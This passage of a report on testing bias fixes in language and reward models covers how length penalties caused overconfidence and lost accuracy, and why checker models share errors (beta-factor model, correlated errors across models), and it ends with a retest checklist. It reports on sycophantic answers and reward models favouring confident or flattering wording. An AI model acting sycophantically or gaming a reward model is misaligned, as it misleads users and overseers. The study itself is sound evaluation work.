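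| Outcome | No penalty | Large penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 204 | 170 |
| Average confidence the model expressed | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Ability of confidence to separate right from wrong answers (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

The penalty shortened answers as intended, and accuracy on a multiple-choice test did not change, so a developer who checked only those two measures would have called the fix a success. Training without the penalty left confidence and trivia accuracy at their original levels, so the penalty caused the damage. Lamparth and colleagues think the penalty discourages hedging, and that reward models then favour the more confident wording. However, the experiment doesn't show that overconfidence caused the wrong answers. Shorter answers may also leave out reasoning the model needs.

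A length penalty could also reward sycophancy. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 answers from eight models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Answers that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others. However, a length penalty had no significant effect on sycophancy in their training experiment.

Developers usually audit such a fix by scoring a fixed set of existing answers. Lamparth and colleagues prove that this cannot be enough. In a case they construct, every possible score on those answers is the same whether the fix improves the model cleanly, improves it while shifting another bias, or harms it by shifting another bias or overcorrecting. The outcome depends on which model goes into training. Even perfect knowledge of how good each existing answer is would not help, because the trained model writes new answers that aren't in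 the audit. The solution is to score the answers the model produces after the fix, and to measure other biases besides the targeted one. This can only rule out shifts in the biases that testers measure.

None of the 30 published fixes they surveyed came with all this evidence. They retested two. One had seemed to remove the bias toward longer answers, reducing the average correlation between length and reward from 0.316 to 0.037. But when they compared answers to the same question, four of the five reward models now scored shorter answers higher, and in three of these the new bias was stronger than the old one. The other fix came from *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026), which reported that it reduced the targeted biases without making the reward models worse. In the retest, it still improved results for four of five reward models.

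### Checks that fail together

Adding a second check may help avoid these problems because it can catch an error whichever bias caused it, but the two checks may share a weakness that makes them miss the same errors. Multiplying their miss rates ignores such common-cause failures. If each check misses 10% of errors, we can conclude that only 1% get past both if the misses are independent.

The simplest correction is the *beta-factor model*. It assumes that a share $\beta$ of each check's misses comes from causes that affect all the checks at once, and that the other misses are independent. If each check misses a share $q$ of errors, then

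$$P(\text{both miss}) \approx \beta q + \left[(1-\beta)q\right]^2.$$

If each check misses 10% of errors ($q = 0.1$) and a fifth of those misses are shared, two checks both miss $0.02 + 0.08^2$, or about 2.6%, of errors. A third check of the same kind lowers this only to about 2.1%, compared with 0.1% if all three were independent. More checks of this kind cannot bring it below 2%, because they all miss the errors with a shared cause.

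A second model that reads the same misleading prompt can be misled by the same doctor's opinion and the same misleading detail. The check in the first table reduced errors with A and B present from 15.9% to 1.6%, but it would reduce them only to 7.9% if those two biases also made it miss half of the errors they cause. Where possible, the checking model should therefore see only what it needs, such as the scan and the proposed diagnosis. Hiding the prompt doesn't remove the checking model's own biases. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) reports that models used to judge answers disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of comparisons designed to test for biases such as a preference for long or vague answers.

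Studies from 2026 suggest that language models share many errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions with four options each. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Two models that picked wrong options at random would agree a third of the time. Some of the agreement comes from flaws in the questions, since a few depended on documents that the models never received and one had a faulty answer option.

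A majority vote of all 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with about 75% for the average model and 90.5% for the best. Voting therefore improved on the average model, although Manrique and colleagues conclude that it doesn't help. But 15 independent models of average quality would reach about 98% by voting. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, which the researchers take as a sign that the models collectively know the answers. That figure means little, because 15 models guessing at random would include at least one right answer on 98.7% of four-option questions.

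Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, measured shared errors in numerical estimates. They asked 15 open models 529 questions about quantities that people can only estimate roughly, and measured errors in powers of ten. If the errors of any two answers have a correlation of $\rho$ across questions, then $N$ answers are worth only

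$$N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. Two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.906, so 30 answers from one model are worth 1.10 independent answers. For answers from different models, the correlation was 0.591, which makes 30 answers worth 1.65.

In teams of five copies of one model, three rounds of discussion reduced disagreement by 93% but barely changed the errors the copies shared. Agreement after a discussion is therefore poor evidence that an answer is right. Teams that mixed five models of similar accuracy had 6.6% lower error than teams of copies of just one of them, but none of the 4,928 mixtures was significantly better than a team of copies of the most accurate model. The models were small (3 to 72 billion parameters) and answered without extended thinking, so the figures may differ for the best current models.

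Choosing checkers that differ from one another may help somewhat. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compared 38 models on ten benchmarks. They counted how often two models gave the same wrong answer and subtracted the agreement expected by chance, given how likely the other models were to choose each wrong answer. They also measured how much the models' writing differed by testing how well a file-compression program could use patterns in one model's text to compress another's. On a scale where 0 means no more shared errors than chance, the pairs with the most similar patterns scored 0.167 and the least similar pairs scored 0.086. Shared errors showed no such trend when pairs were compared by how much their answers differed in meaning. Even the least similar pairs shared more errors than chance, and nobody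 has yet shown that choosing models this way makes a system of checks more reliable.

Measuring how often the planned checks fail together is more direct. Testers can give both checks the same 1,000 known errors. If each check misses 100 and the checks are independent, about 10 errors should get past both. If 26 get past both, about a fifth of the misses have a shared cause. The known errors need to come from prompts with the combination under study, because two checks can be independent on ordinary mistakes and still fail together when a prompt misleads both.

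### What to retest

The fix may itself interact with the biases. In Litvak's phishing experiment, for instance, a security instruction helped under one system prompt and did harm under another. Testers should therefore treat the fix as another factor and run every condition below with and without it, on the same questions. If the fix involves training, they should score new answers from the retrained model.

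- The original combination, with questions and wordings that nobody used while developing the fix. Confirming a drop from 15.9% to 2.3% takes only about 70 answers with the fix and 70 without. Showing that the remaining error rate is below 1% takes about 300 answers without a single error.
- Every subset of the combination, including each bias alone and no bias at all. In the car experiment, the loss from a wrong object grew while the loss from the full combination shrank.
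- Nearby combinations. Testers can replace one bias with a similar one, make a cue stronger, change the order, or add another bias that favours the same wrong answer. If the fix removed a contributor, they should concentrate on combinations that never included it. They should also include a few biases that favour other answers, in case the fix has removed something that was cancelling them out.
- Biases that the fix did not target. Lamparth and colleagues recommend measuring at least length, confidence and sycophancy, with two or more different starting models. For social biases, *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (2026) uses a design that measures bias on nine attributes before and after training a model to remove gender bias.
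- The joint misses of any checks, measured on errors that the original combination causes.
- The benefits that the fix may have cost. If it makes a model less deferential to experts, testers should include prompts in which the expert is right. If it adds a check, they should count false alarms on ordinary prompts. They should also repeat basic tests of ability, since *The Autonomy Tax* (2026) describes defence training that left agents unable to do simple tasks, sometimes from the very first step. Small losses are expensive to detect. With separate questions for each version, confirming a drop in accuracy from 85% to 84% takes about 20,500 answers per version, though asking both versions the same questions reduces this number.
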